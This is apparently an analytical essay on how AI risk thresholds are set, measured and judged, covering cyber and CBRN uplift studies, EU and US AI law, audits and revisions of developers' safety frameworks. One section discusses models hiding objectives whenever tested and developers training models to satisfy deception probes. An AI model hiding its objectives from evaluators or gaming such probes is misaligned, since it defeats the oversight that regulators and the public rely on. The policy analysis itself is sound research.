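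This threshold is easy to check, but its wording makes it sound more statistical than it is. It applies when the lower confidence bound on the completion rate is above zero, and a single success is always enough, so the result depends heavily on the number of attempts. A model that truly succeeds 5% of the time would trigger the rule in 40% of ten-attempt tests and 92% of fifty-attempt tests. The proposal would fix the number in advance, along with the computing budget and the test software, but it doesn't specify the number. A developer that chose it would have a reason to keep it small.

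For biological weapons, the paper uses the same formula with casualties in place of dollars, but it doesn't reach a number. Records of breaches and fraud provide some check on the cyber estimates, but sophisticated biological attacks are so rare that nobody can observe the number of attempts, the success rate or the harm. Expert panels can estimate these, but there is no record of real attacks to test their estimates against.

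The tests are also incomplete. Models already score near the maximum on some questions about the early, informational stages, while the later, practical stages have no agreed test. Anthropic's trials with human participants come closest to covering the whole process, but outsiders can't repeat them. Participants with Claude Opus 4 scored 1.82 times as well as those without it. The ratio was 1.97 for Opus 4.5, just under the 2 that Anthropic had set as its signal, and slightly lower for the next model. The trials were small and reported without confidence intervals, so the differences may be noise.

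Anterola and colleagues therefore describe the form a threshold would take once the evidence exists. The simulated success rate would have to rise by more than a preset ratio, such as 2, and the increase would have to come from the stages that currently hold attackers back.

**Automated AI research.** For AI systems that speed up AI development, the paper drops expected harm as the basis for its threshold, because nothing comparable has happened before. Instead, a model crosses the threshold if it causes AI progress to run at least five times faster than trend for at least three months.

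The figure of five comes from the developers' own policies. OpenAI's threshold is progress at five times the normal speed for several months, and Anthropic's is double the normal speed, which the paper takes as an average over a year. Doubling the speed for a year yields 12 extra months of progress. Five times the speed for three months also yields 12, because each month adds four extra months. The two thresholds are equal only if "several months" means three. At six months, OpenAI's would yield 24 extra months of progress.

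The paper measures progress with the Epoch Capabilities Index, a composite of many benchmarks from the research group Epoch AI. Anthropic's best model scored 145 in November 2025, and Mythos Preview scored 161 134 days later, a rate of 43.6 points a year. Two earlier Claude models, 16 points and 357 days apart, give a trend of 16.4 points a year. The ratio of the two rates is 2.66, well short of the threshold of 5. By my arithmetic, Mythos Preview would have needed a score of about 175 to cross it.

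An outsider can recompute all of this, which makes it the most checkable of the three results, though it has limitations. The method requires a trend fitted to a developer's scores over a fixed period, but the example uses two models. The scores come from Anthropic's own version of the index, which isn't directly comparable with the public one. The ratio also can't show whether AI caused the speed-up.

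The larger problem is that five was chosen only because the developers' policies already allow it. A company whose progress doubled for a whole year would reach the rate in Anthropic's threshold without crossing the shared one. A minimum that all the companies would accept may have to be this lenient.

### What an auditor could verify

The paper classifies its inputs by the evidence each would need. The main ones are:

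| Input | Where the paper gets it | What an auditor would need |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Completions of the simulated attack | Tests by Britain's AI Security Institute and OpenAI | The model, the simulation and a fixed computing budget |
| Total cost of cybercrime | A published estimate | Public surveys and data on reported losses |
| Split among kinds of attack | The authors' judgement | Victim surveys, breach records and insurance claims |
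| Release multipliers | The authors' judgement | Failure rates of customer checks, monitoring and other safeguards |
| Success rates for biological attacks | No usable estimate yet | Expert panels, with no real attacks to check them against |
| Capability scores and dates | Anthropic's report on its model | Public scores, plus the date the model was first available internally |

The release multipliers are the worst case, because they can determine whether a model is acceptable and the company holds much of the evidence for them. Anterola and colleagues conclude that outsiders can partly verify the cyber threshold now, but that nobody can enforce it until an organization has the power to demand these records.

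### Criteria for weapons uplift

Another approach is to measure how much a model helps people in an experiment, known as "uplift", instead of estimating harm in the world. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) sets out criteria for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons and tries them on an unnamed model before its release. The team came from Amazon and the firm Nemesys Insights.

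The criteria first define who takes part. In most domains participants must have passed at least one relevant college course but not have finished a degree in the subject, so that they can follow technical advice without already being experts. The scenarios must involve mass harm, generally at least 100 casualties, and cover the main stages of an attack. The remaining criteria concern the model:

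- material uplift: the model improves people's plans beyond what public sources allow
- expert-level instruction: experts rate at least 10% of sampled conversations as equal to teaching by a specialist
- technical instruction: more than 70% of the plans made with the model involve at least one conversation with practical scientific guidance
- reliability: experts' ratings of the plans' chance of success exceed figures taken from past incidents.

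A model exceeds the overall threshold only if it exceeds all four.

In the study, 527 participants wrote plans that nobody carried out. One group had only internet search. Another used the model from the start. The third planned without the model on the first day and revised the same plan with it on the second. This let the researchers compare plans written with and without the model and measure how much it improved an existing plan. Four to six experts scored each plan without knowing whether its author had used the model.

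Uplift counts as material if some measure of plan quality improves in both comparisons, by a statistically significant amount and by at least 10% of the measure's scale. In the results below, the thresholds are in brackets.

| Domain | Material uplift | Expert-level instruction (10%) | Rated chance of delivery | Rated chance of mass casualties |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Chemical | No | 69% | 11% (55%) | 11% (3%) |
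| Biological | No | 19% | 7% (26%) | 2.6% (4%) |
| Radiological | Yes | 68% | 23% (7%) | 21% (2%) |
| Nuclear | No | 26% | 8% (17%) | Not assessed |

The model exceeded the technical instruction threshold in every domain, at 96% or more, so that criterion did not distinguish between domains. It exceeded all the thresholds only in the radiological domain. The developers then changed the model's training and its content filter, and Gupta and colleagues report that the model no longer exceeded the thresholds in a repeat test.

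An outsider can trace some of these thresholds. The radiological 7% comes from a database of past plots, in which 3 of 42 led to use. The biological 4% has a weaker basis, because none of the 89 recorded plots caused 100 casualties and the team instead counted the four that caused at least ten. A threshold based on 100 casualties would have been zero, and the model's 2.6% would have exceeded it. The nuclear 17% comes from a database that isn't public. The 10% and 70% for the two instruction criteria come from discussion with the experts.

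The rule for material uplift can also conflict with the expected-harm method. If a model raised the rated chance of delivery from 7% to 16%, the gain of 9 points on a 100-point scale would be too small to count as material, but it would more than double the expected harm with the other inputs held fixed. The rule also treats an inconclusive result as no uplift, so a model passes if the study is too small to detect an effect.

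Still, Gupta and colleagues wrote down the participants, the comparison and the rule, so another team could run the same study or dispute a particular number. Uplift figures without that detail are hard to interpret. For Claude Opus 4, their summary of earlier studies lists an uplift of 2.53 times, while *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* gives 1.82, and Anthropic's signal of 2 lies between them.

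### Numbers or descriptions

Most developers' thresholds are descriptions, such as "meaningful assistance to novices", and there are decent reasons for this. *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, contrasts AI with aviation, where regulators can set an acceptable chance of catastrophic failure per flight hour because they have data and understand how aircraft fail. AI has little historical data and may fail in new ways, so the Forum prefers capability thresholds until risk estimates improve. Koessler and colleagues also worry that an unreliable estimate can make a poor decision look well founded. The $67.9 billion figure is a fair example, because it has three significant digits but rests on an estimate with a tenfold range.

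Thresholds tied to a test also go out of date. Anterola and colleagues had to reject one cybersecurity benchmark because models already scored about 93% on it. Publishing exact tests and thresholds for weapons raises the same objection as publishing attack prompts, that it helps attackers.

A vague threshold leaves the verdict to whoever wrote it. Jackson and colleagues note that the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI asks for "state of the art" risk modelling without defining it, and that experts don't agree on what it is. Anthropic has said, in a report on one of its models, that it is hard to be confident whether a model passes the company's lower threshold for biological and chemical weapons. If the company that wrote the threshold struggles to tell, an outsider is unlikely to do better. When a threshold is calculated from numbers, outsiders can at least dispute a particular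 input.

I find the reply stronger, though it doesn't require putting a dollar value on everything. False precision is a reason to publish ranges and show which conclusions hold across them, as the cyber analysis does for public access. Outdated tests are a reason to date thresholds and replace them. Secrecy is a harder problem, but a developer can still derive its thresholds, and confidential reviewers could check the derivation along with the test prompts.

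*Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) proposes using Bayesian networks to move gradually from descriptions to numbers. These networks are diagrams of linked events in which the probability of each event depends on the ones before it. Analysts can update them as test results or incidents arrive. The method makes assumptions visible but needs many probabilities, and Jackson and colleagues warn that experts struggle to give well-calibrated ones.

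A threshold can also be checkable without a number that someone has to justify. For example, two evaluators with the same simulation and budget could test whether "the model completes the simulated attack." This may explain why verifiability got more support than numerical thresholds in *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (Schuett, Choi and colleagues, 2025), which asked 166 experts in 2024 to rate 98 statements from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree). The statement that outsiders should be able to verify thresholds scored highest, at 1.56. The statement that thresholds should be at least partly numerical scored 0.62, and about a third of respondents were neutral on it.

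The experts agreed much more about who should set thresholds. Letting AI companies set them alone scored −1.43, the lowest of any statement. But private-sector respondents were slightly against deriving capability thresholds from risk thresholds (−0.08), while everyone else was moderately in favour (0.70).

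## Who sets and judges the criteria under AI law

Most AI law comes close to the arrangement those experts liked least, in which AI companies set thresholds alone. These laws contain many numbers, but most of them determine which companies are covered, how fast a company must report an incident and how large a fine it risks. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if training it took more than 10²⁵ operations. California's law starts at 10²⁶ operations. Neither law sets a numerical limit on how dangerous such a model may be.

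The EU regulates some AI systems as "high-risk" because of how they are used, and regulates general-purpose models separately. The American state laws cover large developers of the most capable models, called frontier models. In the table, a notified body is an outside assessor that a national authority has approved.

| Rules | Sets the threshold | Measures | Judges | What the public sees |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
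| EU, high-risk system, internal control | Provider | Provider | Provider | CE marking and an entry in an EU database |
| EU, high-risk system, notified body | Provider | Provider; the body can retest | Notified body | The same |
| EU Code of Practice, general-purpose models | Developer | Developer, usually with outside evaluators | Developer | Summaries, if the risk calls for them |
| California, SB 53 | Developer | Developer | Developer | The framework and a report on each new model |
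| New York, RAISE Act (from January 2027) | Developer | Developer | Developer | The framework |
| Illinois, SB 315 (audits from 2028) | Developer | Developer | Developer, then an independent auditor each year | The framework |

In every row the company sets its own threshold. Public authorities mostly come in afterwards, by inspecting, suing or fining.

### High-risk systems in the EU

Hiring software is on the EU's high-risk list, so the vendor of the invented hiring model would have to comply with the high-risk rules once they apply. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed those rules days before they were due to apply in August 2026. According to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026), they now apply from 2 December 2027 to uses such as recruitment, credit scoring and education, and from 2 August 2028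 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices, toys and lifts.

The amended text on the European Commission's *Article 9* page requires providers to test a system before selling it, against "prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds" that suit its intended purpose. Providers therefore may not choose a threshold after seeing the result, but they don't have to lodge it with anyone before the test, so an outsider can't tell when they chose it. The Article also has no decision rule, so the vendor's 0.75 could pass or fail a threshold of 0.8. Finally, providers must reduce the remaining risk until it "is judged to be acceptable", but that sentence doesn't specify who judges it.

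The condition that thresholds must suit the intended purpose is weaker than it looks, because the Act defines intended purpose as the use the provider intends, as described in the provider's own instructions, sales material and documentation. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up copy of the law, shows no change to this definition. A vendor that describes its model as a tool for sorting applications before a recruiter reads them all can defend a lower threshold than a vendor that describes its model as drawing up the shortlist, even if customers use both products in the same way.

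According to the European Commission's *Article 15* page, providers must declare a system's accuracy, and the metrics behind it, in the instructions for use that buyers receive. The hiring vendor could declare its 86%, which is true but means little. The instructions must cover performance for particular groups only "when appropriate", so the ratio of 0.75 might not appear. The threshold belongs in the technical documentation, along with dated and signed test reports. The provider keeps that documentation for the authorities, and a rejected applicant sees neither it nor the instructions.

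The preamble gives regulators one yardstick that the vendor doesn't control. It ties the right level of accuracy to the "generally acknowledged state of the art", as worded in *Recital 74*, the law firm Mishcon de Reya's copy of the passage. If most hiring tools reached a ratio of 0.9, a vendor would struggle to defend 0.75. But the yardstick only helps once somebody has compared the tools on the same metric.

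Article 43 determines who judges compliance. The hiring vendor would use the internal control procedure in Annex VI. It checks that its quality management system meets the Act, uses its technical documentation to assess whether the model complies, and checks that it built and monitors the model as documented. It then signs a declaration of conformity and applies the CE marking, the EU's mark for compliant products. No outsider takes part before the sale. Nearly every use on the high-risk list follows this route. Regulated products instead go through the assessment their own safety laws already require, which often involves an outside body.

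Biometric systems, such as face recognition, are the exception. Their providers can use internal control only if they have fully applied harmonised standards or the specifications the Commission issues in their place. Otherwise a notified body has to assess the quality management system and the technical documentation under Annex VII. The body can examine the training and test data, demand more evidence, and run its own tests if the provider's don't satisfy it. It could presumably refuse a certificate because the provider's threshold was too lenient, so it would judge the threshold as well as the result.

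Harmonised standards are technical standards that European standards bodies write at the Commission's request. A provider that follows one is legally presumed to meet the requirements the standard covers. These standards are the obvious place for shared thresholds and decision rules, but they are late. According to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026), the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. By October 2026, one standard had appeared, on quality management, and the rest were still in development.

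A quality management standard covers how an organisation runs its processes, so the vendor could follow it fully and still choose 0.7. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues expected the other standards to be mostly procedural too. According to Legal 500, the new dates are fixed whether or not the standards are ready, so providers may have to declare conformity without any shared numbers. For biometric systems, the law requires an outside assessor until the standards exist, after which a provider that applies them can assess itself.

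Providers also help decide whether the rules cover them. A provider can conclude that its system, although on the high-risk list, poses no significant risk and is exempt. *Digital Omnibus On AI* (De Smedt, 2026) reports that the political deal behind the Omnibus kept the duty to register such systems in the EU database, so outsiders can at least find out that the provider claimed an exemption. They may not learn much more, since the Omnibus also cut the information that providers must register, according to Mondaq's *The AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026).

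Systems already on sale when the rules start to apply are exempt until someone significantly changes their design. In Soares (2026), *EU's AI Act Delays Let High-Risk Systems Dodge Oversight*, Laura Caroli, who helped negotiate the Act, warned that a system sold before December 2027, such as hiring software, "may remain outside the AI Act indefinitely". A vendor whose system has a ratio of 0.75 therefore has a good reason to sell early.

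### The Code of Practice for general-purpose models

The rules for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025, and the Commission has been able to fine their providers since August 2026. Providers of models that pose systemic risk must evaluate them, including by adversarial testing (deliberately trying to make them misbehave), and must assess and reduce the risks. The Act doesn't define an acceptable result. The Code of Practice, a voluntary document from July 2025, gives more detail.

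Under the Code's safety and security chapter, each signatory writes its own framework, which defines tiers for each systemic risk based mainly on what a model can do. The tiers must be measurable, and at least one must lie beyond what the model has reached. The signatory explains how it will use the tiers to decide whether a risk is acceptable, and adds a safety margin for uncertainty, the Code's nearest equivalent to a guard band. It then makes the decision itself and goes ahead only if it finds the risk acceptable.

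*Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), a specimen by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, illustrates what the Code leaves open. A model reaches its cyber tier when it can solve, half the time, hacking challenges that take a median human expert eight hours. An outsider with the challenges could test that. The tier for sabotage inside an AI company lists outcomes, such as undermining safety research, but no test for them. For harmful manipulation, METR left a placeholder where a measurable tier should go. METR notes that the Code doesn't prescribe any of these tiers and that developers are free to choose others. Since even an organisation that specialises in such tests left one tier undefined, signatories' frameworks probably vary a good deal.

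The Code does more about measurement, requiring signatories to have qualified independent evaluators test the model in addition to their own tests. This doesn't apply if the model is at least as safe as one already assessed, or if the signatory searched early, for instance through a public call, and found nobody suitable. In the second case, the signatory can go ahead but must allow for the extra uncertainty when deciding whether the risk is acceptable. The signatory chooses the evaluators and makes the final decision. METR's specimen describes the evaluators' role accurately when it says their assessment "may inform decisions".

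Signing the Code doesn't prove that a company complies with the Act. The Commission presents the Code as a practical tool comparable to harmonised standards, but only the standards carry a legal presumption of compliance, and by October 2026 the Commission hadn't requested a standard for general-purpose models, as European Parliament Research reports. The Code also binds only its signatories, and Meta declined to sign. The Commission's power to demand documents, evaluate models itself and impose fines gives the Code some force. The Commission could still reject a threshold that a developer had chosen for convenience, but only after the model's release and only if it investigated.

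### California, New York and Illinois

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, has been in force since January 2026. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must publish a framework that includes how they define and assess thresholds for catastrophic capabilities and how they use outside assessors. When they release a new model, they must publish a summary of their risk assessment and state how far third parties were involved. They can redact trade secrets and security-sensitive details.

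The law also requires developers to follow the framework they publish, which makes a company's own criterion legally binding. Suppose the developer in the earlier example writes its promise of a failure rate under 50% into its framework. Without the law, the company would risk only embarrassment by breaking that promise. Under SB 53, releasing a model with a failure rate of 52% is a violation, even though no legislator chose 50% or considered whether it was safe. The Attorney General can seek a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation. A materially false or misleading statement about following the framework is a separate violation.

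Holding a developer to its own framework works only if the framework's promises are definite. If the framework says that the developer will release models whose safeguards "sufficiently minimise" the risk, the Attorney General has to prove that the safeguards were insufficient under wording the company chose. The first public allegation of a breach, against OpenAI, depended on the meaning of a passage in OpenAI's own framework. A company that sets a precise threshold therefore risks a penalty for missing it, which a company without one largely avoids. The legislature could have countered this by requiring testable thresholds, but SB 53 requires only that developers describe their approach.

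Developers can also change their commitments, and SB 53 gives them 30 days to publish a material change to the framework, with their reasons. As worded, the law apparently lets a developer raise its limit to 55%, release the model the next day and explain the change a few weeks later. This is still better than a silent change, because anyone can compare the old text with the new. The penalty for one violation is at most 0.2% of a covered developer's annual revenue, so embarrassment may remain the bigger deterrent.

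New York's RAISE Act takes the same approach from January 2027. According to *New York RAISE Act* (The Paypers, a payments news site, November 2026), developers must publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California. Fines reach $1 million for a first violation. The shorter deadline helps the state learn about incidents sooner, but it doesn't change who decides beforehand that a model is safe enough.

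Illinois's SB 315 changes that a little. The law firm Morrison Foerster describes it as the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028 (*Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, July 2026). If the law sets no thresholds, auditors would probably judge a developer against its own framework. An auditor could then catch a developer that released at 52% against a limit of 50%, but could do little about one that set its limit at 70%. *Frontier AI Auditing* recommends that auditors choose the criteria themselves, which would address this problem but make different auditors' verdicts hard to compare. Under New York City's hiring-audit law, an independent auditor calculates the ratio and the public can read it, but the law sets no pass mark.

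### Counting provisions in twenty jurisdictions

The same pattern holds well beyond these laws. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* covers the EU and nineteen countries and territories, including Britain, Japan, Brazil and Kenya. None of them currently hosts a frontier developer. Five researchers reviewed laws, guidance, strategies and draft bills up to July 2026 and coded each relevant provision separately. A provision counted under evaluation and verification only if it identified both who had to measure or check something and what they had to measure or check. A duty to hold an annual audit that didn't specify what to audit didn't qualify, so the count already excludes the vaguest rules.

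Of the 136 provisions that qualified, 90 allow self-assessment and 30 allow assessment by an independent third party. These groups overlap, so between 60 and 90 provisions, or at least 44% of the total, allow self-assessment without offering an independent alternative. In the mapping, the great majority of provisions name a kind of test but omit the threshold, the benchmark and the conditions for failure. Safety testing appears in 21 provisions, and human uplift testing, the method behind the weapons criteria of Gupta and colleagues, appears in two.

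The legal texts support this, with one qualification. Article 9 of the AI Act requires defined thresholds, but it applies to high-risk systems such as the hiring model. The mapping covers general-purpose AI, for which the corresponding Article 55 requires testing without mentioning a threshold. The mapping also states that even the EU does not require third parties. This is correct for the Act, but the Code requires companies that sign it to use them, with exceptions.

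The figure of 90 out of 136 is a count of clauses, most of which have little force. Only six are in binding law, and only two of those, one in the EU and one in South Korea, impose an evaluation duty on the company that built the model. A clause in a stalled Chilean bill counts as much as Article 55. The researchers also coded the texts, not how they are applied. A Japanese expert told them that companies understand ministry guidance to mean "obey", so a clause coded as voluntary may be treated as an order. They based their categories partly on EU law, which favours the EU in the comparison, and they warn against generalising from a sample they picked for its range.

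According to the mapping, many of the existing independent checks come from older regulators. The central bank of the United Arab Emirates expects licensed financial firms to have qualified outsiders review the cybersecurity of their AI suppliers every year. Dubai's financial free zone runs a certification scheme under its data protection commissioner. These regulators already had outside assessors and power over the firms, and they extended both to AI.

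Governments have also set up their own testing bodies, but of eleven jurisdictions with a body that evaluates AI, only the EU has one that can act on what it finds. Britain's AI Security Institute tests frontier models for dangerous capabilities, but companies choose which models to submit, and the Institute can't compel changes. So a government can test a model and still leave the developer to judge the results. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), which scored 24 countries on public information, similarly found that most were relatively well prepared in their institutions but weaker in evaluation, verification and compliance. Its contributors include staff of Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent, although the finding doesn't flatter governments or companies.

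### The audit gap

Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands*, ask whether anyone could check a safety claim, whoever is assigned to do it. They call a claim fragile if an independent party can't reproducibly check it under comparable conditions, or if the kind of evidence offered can't support it. A fragile claim can still be true. The vendor's claim about its shortlisting ratio isn't fragile if employers can recompute the ratio from their own records. The claim that a model has no hidden objectives is fragile even if the developer publishes every test, because a model that hides an objective whenever it is being tested leaves the same record as a model that has none.

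To see how far laws depend on such claims, Seth and Sankarapu coded 21 instruments, ranging from the AI Act to voluntary codes and company frameworks. They used a scale of access to the model:

- behavioural: sending inputs and reading outputs
- outside-the-box: documentation as well
- grey-box: some view of the model's internals
- white-box: the weights and the training process
- state-embedded: checks by a state with special legal powers.

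An instrument's audit gap is the difference between the level of access that its accepted evidence assumes and the level that outside testers routinely get under voluntary agreements. An instrument is rated green if the testers' access is sufficient, amber if better access arrangements could close the gap, and red if closing it would take access that nobody provides at scale.

The table has 16 amber rows, three red ones, one that is part green and part amber (Singapore's AI Verify testing toolkit), and one with no color code. The text reports four red rows, apparently because SB 1047, the California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, was counted twice. Four of the 21 rows were checked against the primary legal text, and the others rely on secondary sources.

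The colour codes don't follow from the definition. Nine rows assume only behavioural access, the lowest level, which outside testers already have. By the definition all nine should be green, but eight are amber. SB 53 and the AI Act's Article 55 have the same access level, behavioural plus documentation, but SB 53 is red and Article 55 is amber. The colours seem to reflect how demanding a claim Seth and Sankarapu read into each law. For SB 53, that claim is that the model has no hidden objectives. The statute requires developers to assess catastrophic risks, including a model evading their control, and to publish a summary, but not to declare the risk absent. Seth and Sankarapu also wrongly state that SB 53 dropped civil penalties, although it is one of the four rows they checked.

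They acknowledge that the coding is partly a matter of judgement and expect disagreement over borderline rows. They also consider the possibility that many of these laws deliberately regulate process because nobody can verify the outcome, which would make the gap largely a design choice. Their underlying point about hidden objectives still holds despite these problems, but it applies better to developers' safety reports than to the statutes' requirements.

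Their remedy is to make laws distinguish between claims that tests can support and claims that they can't, and to add evidence from inside the model. In a proposed pilot, a developer would claim, for example, that its model reliably refuses to help make biological weapons, and would support this with three pieces of evidence:

- a linear probe, which is a simple classifier that reads the model's internal activity and predicts whether a request is of the forbidden kind
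- an experiment that alters parts of the model to find which ones the refusals depend on
- a comparison showing that the mechanism appeared during safety training.

An independent verifier would reproduce all three on secure hardware and publish the outcome either way.

Unlike the laws above, the pilot would not let the developer set the threshold. The verifier or another independent body would fix minimum scores in advance, and the developer could agree to stricter ones but not looser ones. One minimum is a probe score of 0.95, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Seth and Sankarapu base it on an earlier study in which probes scored between 0.96 and 0.999 at detecting deceptive answers. The minimum therefore reflects what one method achieved in one study, and doesn't show how much undetected deception would be acceptable. Seth and Sankarapu concede that a developer could train a model to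 satisfy the probe, and that the full procedure isn't yet practical for the largest models. Their paper also both identifies the problem with the laws and proposes the remedy. Because its coding scheme ranks laws by access to a model's internals, it was likely to find that they lack such access.

### Why regulators accept self-assessment

When the Commission proposed the AI Act in 2021, it argued that expertise in auditing AI was only starting to build up, and that internal checks with strong enforcement afterwards were reasonable for an early phase. The final Act keeps that reasoning in its preamble, which supports limiting outside assessment at least initially, partly because of the current experience of product-safety certifiers. Article 43 lets the Commission extend assessment by notified bodies to other high-risk uses after considering how well internal control has worked and whether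 those bodies have the capacity.

The second argument is cost. The preamble to the Omnibus attributes a heavier compliance burden than legislators had expected to late standards and late national arrangements for conformity assessment. According to Mondaq, the Omnibus also extended lighter assessment procedures from small firms to companies with up to about 750 employees. Another argument is speed, since developers update models often and can rerun their own tests on each version faster than they can book an outside assessor. Governments that want a domestic AI industry have a further motive. The twenty-jurisdiction mapping reports a Canadian expert's view that Canada prefers sector-by-sector rules because its priority is commercialisation.

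Critics have reasonable answers to some of these points. Capacity grows when a law creates demand for it, and Illinois has given auditors until 2028 to prepare. Delay also lets systems stay outside the rules. In Soares, the German MEP Sergey Lagodinsky argues that the timetable gives companies an incentive to bring the riskiest systems to market first, since those carry the most obligations. Enforcement after the fact works best when harm is visible, and the harm from a hiring model often isn't.

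The case for self-assessment also doesn't justify the whole practice. Limited capacity, cost and speed are good reasons to let a company run its own tests, but much weaker reasons to let it choose the threshold, because an authority can set a number without testing anything. American agencies did this for hiring in 1978 with a guideline that treats a selection rate below four-fifths of the highest group's rate as evidence of adverse impact. The 0.8 threshold that the hiring vendor fails comes from this guideline. The threshold is crude and ignores sampling error unless someone adds a decision rule, but an applicant's lawyer can apply it without asking the vendor what it considers fair.

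The best argument against having regulators set thresholds is that they often don't know the right number. There is no equivalent for frontier models of the decades of data on hiring, and the harm estimates of Anterola and colleagues can change greatly when one input changes. A regulator that set a 50% threshold today might approve a dangerous model or block a safe one.

Even then, a regulator could require companies to deposit their thresholds and decision rules before testing and to publish them with the results. Article 9 already requires the vendor of the hiring system to define its thresholds before testing. A dated deposit would cost little and would let an inspector check that the vendor had done so, though it wouldn't reveal undisclosed test runs made before the deposit.

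## How developers' safety frameworks state and revise their thresholds

A dated deposit is of little use unless it contains a definite threshold. For the most capable models, the threshold would come from the developer's safety framework. Twelve companies have published such frameworks since the 2024 AI Seoul Summit, where developers promised to do so.

### Scoring twelve frameworks

Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored all twelve frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. They gave each company a score from 0% to 100% on each criterion and published the quotations and reasoning behind it. A promise that the company "will" do something scores higher than a statement that it "may consider" doing it.

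Under the criteria on thresholds, a company should lay out reasoning that an outsider could follow. It should state the most risk it will accept, as a probability and severity of harm, and pair each warning sign with a required level of safeguards. For example, if a model can complete a simulated cyberattack, its safeguards might have to block a stated share of misuse attempts. The company should also explain why that level of safeguards keeps the risk within its limit, and commit to pausing if it can't reach that level.

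Every company scored below 25% on stating how much risk it would accept. Stelling and colleagues found that thresholds often depend on words like "severe" or "acceptable", with no measurable condition. The table lists thresholds under "risk analysis" and audits under "governance".

| Company | Overall | Risk analysis | Governance |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic | 34% | 21% | 49% |
| OpenAI | 33% | 28% | 35% |
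| G42 | 24% | 18% | 38% |
| Meta | 21% | 27% | 15% |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | 21% | 12% |
| Microsoft | 18% | 13% | 25% |
| Amazon | 18% | 16% | 21% |
| xAI | 16% | 21% | 16% |
| NVIDIA | 16% | 11% | 23% |
| Magic | 11% | 14% | 10% |
| Naver | 10% | 7% | 18% |
| Cohere | 8% | 5% | 7% |

A company that copied the best practice among the twelve companies on every criterion would score 75% on governance but only 39% on risk analysis. Companies can therefore improve their governance by copying their rivals, but they will find little to copy that would improve their thresholds.

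Companies earn governance credit for committing to independent audits. On some other criteria, a company that does little testing itself can still get full marks by having third parties do it. The median governance score was 20%. Internal checks were also rare, with seven of the twelve companies scoring 0% for involving internal auditors.

These scores are low partly because the criteria are demanding, and Stelling and colleagues call them aspirational. They also have some stake in the assessment, because three of them helped write the risk management scheme behind the criteria and their organisation, SaferAI, contributed to the framework of G42, which came third.

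A score based on text also can't show what a company does. A firm can score badly because its careful procedures are private and its public document is short, or score well on generous promises that it breaks. xAI had committed to sharing evaluation results but released Grok 4 without a system card, as Nolan (2025) described in *Elon Musk released xAI's Grok 4 without any safety reports*. xAI published one the following month. The scores don't measure the quality of a commitment either. As Stelling and colleagues point out, a company could score well for defining a threshold that is too high to catch a dangerous model, or for promising audits by people without the expertise to do them.

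The scores also go out of date. Anthropic's 34% is for version 2.2 of its policy, which the company replaced in February 2026. Five of the other eleven companies have also published new versions this year.

### Tracing the revisions

When a company revises its framework, outsiders need to know whether the thresholds changed. *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) measured how much a reader could learn about this from the company's own account of the revision, such as a changelog or an announcement.

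Zhu broke each old version into commitments, meaning statements that the company will, aims to or may do something, and looked for the counterpart of each in the next version. A change was material if it altered at least one of these:

- the scope of the commitment
- its threshold or trigger
- who carries it out
- how strongly it binds the company
- what the company discloses
- what follows from a test result.

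The study covers 710 commitments in twelve pairs of consecutive versions, from seven companies. Zhu called a material change announced if someone who read only the company's account would learn that this commitment had changed in this direction. It was partially announced if the account named the commitment, or its general kind, but not the direction or substance of the change. Otherwise it was silent. The silent revision rate then has two forms:

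strict rate = (silent + partially announced) ÷ all material changes

lenient rate = silent ÷ all material changes

Developers published an account of their changes for eight of the twelve revisions. Those eight revisions contained 392 material changes, of which 140 were announced, 134 partially announced and 118 silent. The strict rate, which counts both partially announced and silent changes, is therefore 64%, with a 95% interval of 59% to 69%. The lenient rate, which counts only silent changes, is 30%. Both rates exclude xAI, which published no account of any of its four revisions. Counting its 88 changes as silent would raise the rates to 71% and 43%.

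For thresholds and triggers, the strict rate is 60% and the lenient rate is 18%. Companies usually mention that thresholds of some kind have changed, but often don't say how. Google DeepMind, for example, defined its threshold for AI that speeds up AI research as progress "substantially accelerating (e.g. 2x) from 2020–2024 rates". In the next version, it removed the figure and the dates and referred only to "historical rates", while its announcement said it had "sharpened" its definitions. Meta, by contrast, changed the consequence of a "high" risk rating from "Do not release" to "Deploy with mitigations" and stated that exact change in its changelog.

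Zhu also found nine cases in which companies replaced a file without changing its version number. Most corrected minor errors such as typos, but in one, Meta narrowed its framework's scope from models that match the capabilities of existing ones to models that exceed them. Zhu stored a cryptographic fingerprint of every file, so anyone with an old copy can confirm which text it is.

### Which way the changes went

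Of the 306 changes to existing commitments, 230, or 75%, weakened a commitment, removed it or moved it elsewhere, such as to a companion document. This excludes 173 new commitments. If each of those counts as a strengthening, the share falls to 48% of all changes. Zhu also codes changes that go in both directions as weakenings, and without these mixed cases the 75% falls to 70%. Companies seem to be loosening many old commitments while making new ones, but the counts don't measure whether the new ones make up for the loss.

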